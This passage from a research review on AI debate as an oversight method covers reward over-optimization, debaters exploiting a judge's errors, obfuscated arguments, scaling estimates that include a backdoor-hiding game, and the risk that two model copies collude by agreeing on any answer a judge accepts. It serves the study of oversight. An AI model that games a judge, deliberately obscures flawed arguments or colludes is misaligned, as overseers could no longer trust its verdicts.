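The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how fast exploitation of the proxy reduces that gain. For best-of-N, R peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance.

Best-of-N has a divergence that anyone can calculate. Rank the possible outputs by proxy score from u = 0 (worst) to u = 1 (best). Keeping the best of N samples makes an output of rank u N·u^(N−1) times as likely as before, and averaging the logarithm of this factor gives

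KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. The table uses invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25, to show what a researcher would see at different values of N.

| Samples (N) | Divergence in nats | True quality (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

An experiment that stopped at best-of-16, as Khan and colleagues did for their most accurate debates, would show only the rise. Their debaters made a new selection in each of three rounds. Each speech moved at most 1.8 nats from what the model would normally write, for a total of about 5.5 nats over the whole debate.

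Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point than best-of-N can. Best-of-N needs about 2.7 times as many samples for each extra nat of divergence, whereas each step of reinforcement learning builds on the model produced by the last. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty on divergence, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, d, grows roughly in proportion to the steps. In their formula for reinforcement learning, the whole gain is lost at about 2.7 times the value of d at which it peaks. A run that peaked after 1,000 steps would lose its whole gain by about step 2,700.

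However, divergence in nats is not directly comparable between reinforcement learning and best-of-N. Reinforcement learning takes more divergence to produce the same improvement or the same damage. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

Over-optimization also occurs in preference training without a separate reward model, the family of methods that Arnesen and colleagues used. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, using GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of true quality. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse, so word limits in debate might fail in the same way.

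It is uncertain how much of this carries over to debate, because none of these models faced an opponent. Gao and colleagues' setup resembles a proposer with no critic, and Kenton and colleagues found that adding a critic delayed the decline considerably. It is unclear whether an opponent prevents the decline or only delays it past the end of the run.

Noise in the judge's scores would not by itself make quality decline. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, half of any rise in the score comes from noise, but quality still rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike the proxy's training data. For example, length may indicate quality among ordinary answers but not among very long ones. The danger in debate is that training will produce speeches unlike any the judge handles well.

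Two of Gao and colleagues' results are encouraging. Larger proxies suffered less from over-optimization, so a better judge should allow longer training. And a language model with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimize more than one with 1.2 billion, since both peaked at almost the same divergence. But that comparison covers only two sizes. Gao and colleagues also say their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warn that their laws may not hold for models that can. A developer would also struggle to predict where the peak lies. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect.

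### When the true side runs out of evidence

A story contains a limited number of lines that bear on a question. Once a debater reliably finds the best ones, further training can improve only how it selects, frames and presents them. Those skills may help the false side more, because the true side seldom needs to cut a quotation short. The ratings below are invented and continue the earlier example of the correct-side advantage.

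| Stage of training | True-side rating | False-side rating | Average rating | Predicted judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | −50 | 0 | 64% |
| Learns to find evidence | 250 | 50 | 150 | 76% |
| Evidence nearly exhausted | 350 | 180 | 265 | 73% |
| Improves mainly by exploits | 450 | 380 | 415 | 60% |

Persuasiveness rises at every stage, but accuracy ends lower than it started. Even if the exploits helped both sides equally on average, they could lower accuracy by changing the outcomes of individual debates at random, as in the model of rhetoric described earlier.

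Supporters of debate can reply that an equally trained opponent will expose some exploits, such as shortened quotations. Exploits it can't rebut, such as a confident tone, may eventually stop adding persuasiveness, since a speech can only sound so confident. Debaters may also take longer to run out of evidence when the material is larger than a short story. In a large research project, a more capable debater could keep finding relevant errors long after a weaker one had stopped.

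So the argument doesn't show that accuracy must fall, only that a rising average rating can't rule it out.

### When the judge cannot follow the decisive step

Evidence helps only if the judge can recognize it. Suppose a judge can follow the decisive step in 60% of debates, is right in 95% of those, and guesses between two answers in the rest, for an overall accuracy of 77%. If the debaters move on to harder arguments and the judge can follow the decisive step in only 30% of debates, accuracy drops to about 64%, even if the honest side argues perfectly. It drops to about 57% if the false answer also sounds more plausible, so that the judge is right in only 40% of the debates it can't follow.

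The experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* give some idea of what a judge needs. Debate helped with three of the five pairs of models and made no difference with the other two. The table shows debate's gain in macro-F1 over consultancy and, among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, how often the judge did some checking of its own.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Checking in consultancy | Checking in debate |
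|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

(With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the first pair was 7.3 points.)

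Pairs benefited only when the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who saw the solution alone, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize what the critic had said instead of testing it. Every debater was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that advantage alone was not enough for a pair to benefit.

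Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, especially since both conditions failed together and the three successful pairs were also the most capable. For the code problems, the reviewers sampled only about 20 transcripts for each type of verdict. The checking rates also cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show how carefully judges checked before reaching wrong ones.

The first condition suggests that stronger debaters should help, because a better critic knows more that the judge can use. But wherever debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 ended within three points of the critic's own. A judge that tracks its critic this closely needs the critic's stance to be informative. In this study, the critic was free to agree with the proposer and had not been trained to win, whereas the critics in the reinforcement learning experiments learned to attack nearly everything. If 75% of solutions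 are correct and a critic calls them all wrong, its stance has a macro-F1 of only 0.20, however well the model could tell right from wrong if asked. Training can therefore remove what made the critic useful, even as the underlying model becomes more capable.

### Estimates for wider gaps

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how well oversight works as the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees widens. They ran debate and three other games, including one in which a model hides a backdoor in code and another tries to detect it. They used each model's Elo rating from Chatbot Arena to measure its general ability, and gave it two ratings in each game, one for overseeing and one for trying to defeat oversight.

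The debates lasted three rounds and used 20 questions from each of four datasets, including QuALITY. On three of the datasets, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better or worse at misleading a given judge. On the fourth, ability made little difference in either role. Engels and colleagues find this promising because a good judge might stay effective against very persuasive debaters. But the results don't support the stronger claim that better debaters make a given judge more accurate.

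They then fitted lines to these ratings and estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were rated 400 points above the overseer. At that gap, people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time. The estimate allows for a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, compared with 13.5%, 10.0% and 9.4% for the other games.

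Debate's lead over the other games is misleading, because a judge who guesses at random succeeds 50% of the time in debate and almost never in the others. Engels and colleagues note that debate's curve settles at about 50% as the gap grows, so a rate of 51.7% means the judge contributes almost nothing. Since the debaters' ratings were nearly flat, the decline in the estimate must come mostly from using weaker judges, not from debaters becoming more deceptive.

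The figure is also an extrapolation, because the tested models span only 274 points of general ability and no judge faced a debater 400 points above it. The researchers prompted the models rather than training them to win. If training against a fixed judge teaches debaters to exploit its errors, the debaters' line might slope upwards and the success rate could fall below 50%.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

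Even a perfectly attentive judge needs the honest debater to locate the flaw in a false argument. Suppose Alice supports a false claim with 99 sub-claims that must all be true, and one of them is false. If finding the false one takes more computation than either debater has, Bob, the honest debater, can only pick a sub-claim at random, and he will miss the flaw 98 times out of 99. Alice may not know where it is either, so questioning her won't help. The judge can't simply reject every argument of this kind, because a sound argument with 99 true steps looks the same.

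Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. It may get worse as debaters grow stronger, because building a long, flawed argument can be far easier than finding the error in it.

Theorists have responded by restricting the arguments that debaters may use. The guarantee for prover–estimator debate requires a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny errors in the estimator's probabilities. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, propose a simpler protocol for the same class of problems:

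1. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Her answers must imply the original claim under a rule that everyone accepted beforehand.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
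4. After d rounds, a person judges the last sub-claim. Alice wins if her answer matches the person's.

The sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight Bob can assign to the sub-claims such that every set of errors that could overturn the conclusion has a combined weight of at least 1. If Alice is wrong and Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one, even if he doesn't know which ones are false.

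For example, suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of those 66. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9, and checking one of them at random exposes a false claim with a probability of at least 17/66, or about 26%. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn it. Then ρ is 50, and she loses at once if the limit on ρ is 4. The argument with 99 sub-claims that must all be true has a ρ of 99, so it loses too.

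The chance of catching a false claim in one run is at least ρ^(−d), where d is the number of rounds. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64, and 191 runs give a 95% chance of catching Alice at least once. Checking every branch of the argument would take 99³, or about 970,000, human judgments. But with ten rounds, the same 95% chance requires about three million runs.

Li and colleagues prove that, on every individual question, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The guarantee for prover–estimator debate holds only on average over questions, and the second debater's winning strategy may depend on how the first one cheats. Li and colleagues expect their stronger property to make training more stable, but their result is a theorem, not a training experiment. In Guan and Hou's experiments, small models barely learned to play prover–estimator debate.

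The proof also assumes that Alice can answer every sub-claim she might have to defend and that a low-sensitivity argument for the truth exists. Many mathematical proofs fail the second condition when written as a list of steps, because a single wrong step invalidates them. Li and colleagues consider this restriction natural where fuzzy human judgment is involved, since people should distrust a conclusion that depends on every one of many uncertain judgments being right. They also prove that no other protocol that gets information about human judgment only through questions can do substantially better.

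Human error is a more practical difficulty, because the theorem treats the person's final answer as correct by definition. If people wrongly rejected 1% of true sub-claims, an honest Alice would lose at least one of her 191 runs about 85% of the time. The developer would have to compare failure rates instead, and a 1% error rate is hard to distinguish from the 1-in-64 chance of catching a lie. If a debater can talk the person into a wrong answer on the last sub-claim, the protocol offers no protection, although a single small claim leaves less room for manipulation than a whole debate.

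### Asking the models to agree

Another response is to tell the models to look for the truth together instead of trying to beat each other, as Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did with two models in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. In each of up to five turns, the models identified the point their disagreement rested on, and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge then read the exchange and gave a verdict. In the debates used for comparison, each model had to defend its original answer for five rounds.

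Jiang and colleagues used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, many at graduate level, on which exactly one model in a pair had initially been right. The pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, answered only about 20% of the questions correctly on their own. Averaged over 12 combinations of dataset, judge and pair, accuracy was 62.1% with disagreement resolution and 49.2% with debate.

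Jiang and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that a judge who understands nothing must guess between two conflicting answers, so accuracy in debate falls towards 50%. Models that settle the question themselves need little from the judge. Their theorem requires the models' confidence to match how often they are right. If the final mean squared error of that confidence is at most b for both models, both end up with the right answer at least 1 − 8b of the time. Averaged over all the models' moves in the experiment, the error was roughly 0.24 to 0.27. At that level the bound is negative and guarantees nothing, so support for the claim has to come from the experimental results.

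The 13-point lead does not seem to come merely from the collaborating models deferring to the stronger of the two. When Jiang and colleagues resampled the questions so that each model was right about half the time, disagreement resolution still won in 11 of the 12 combinations.

Other baselines make the lead less impressive:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Stronger model of each pair, alone | 64.6% |
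| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Debate | 49.2% |

More than half of disagreement resolution's lead over debate comes from debate doing worse than double consultancy, in which the two sides are argued separately with no interaction. Disagreement resolution beat double consultancy by five points overall but did slightly worse than it with GPT-4o and Claude. A developer who knew which model was stronger would have done better by accepting its answers.

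The debates may also have been unusually poor. The debaters used no best-of-N selection, and some of the scores are hard to explain. With GPT-4o-mini judging GPT-4o and Claude on one of the resampled datasets, debate scored only 24.2%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between the two answers. Either the false arguments were much more convincing, or the judge often chose an answer that neither debater had defended, which the study's formal definition of the task allows. Debate's disadvantage also depended on the judge. Jiang and colleagues ranked three judges by how well they did alone. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge, but debate was ahead by about three points with the other two.

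A larger problem is that the judge hardly took part. The models reached agreement on at least 96% of questions, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer at least 99.5% of the time. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often two sincere models persuade each other of the correct answer. Jiang and colleagues assume this sincerity and acknowledge that both protocols are vulnerable without it.

The study also left the models' incentives unchanged, because it changed only their instructions and involved no training. A reward can override such instructions, as it did with Kenton and colleagues' critic. To train disagreement resolution without an answer key, a developer would have to reward agreement, the judge's approval or both. Two copies of a model could then earn full reward by agreeing on any answer the judge would accept. Irving and colleagues made debate a zero-sum game because of this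 danger.
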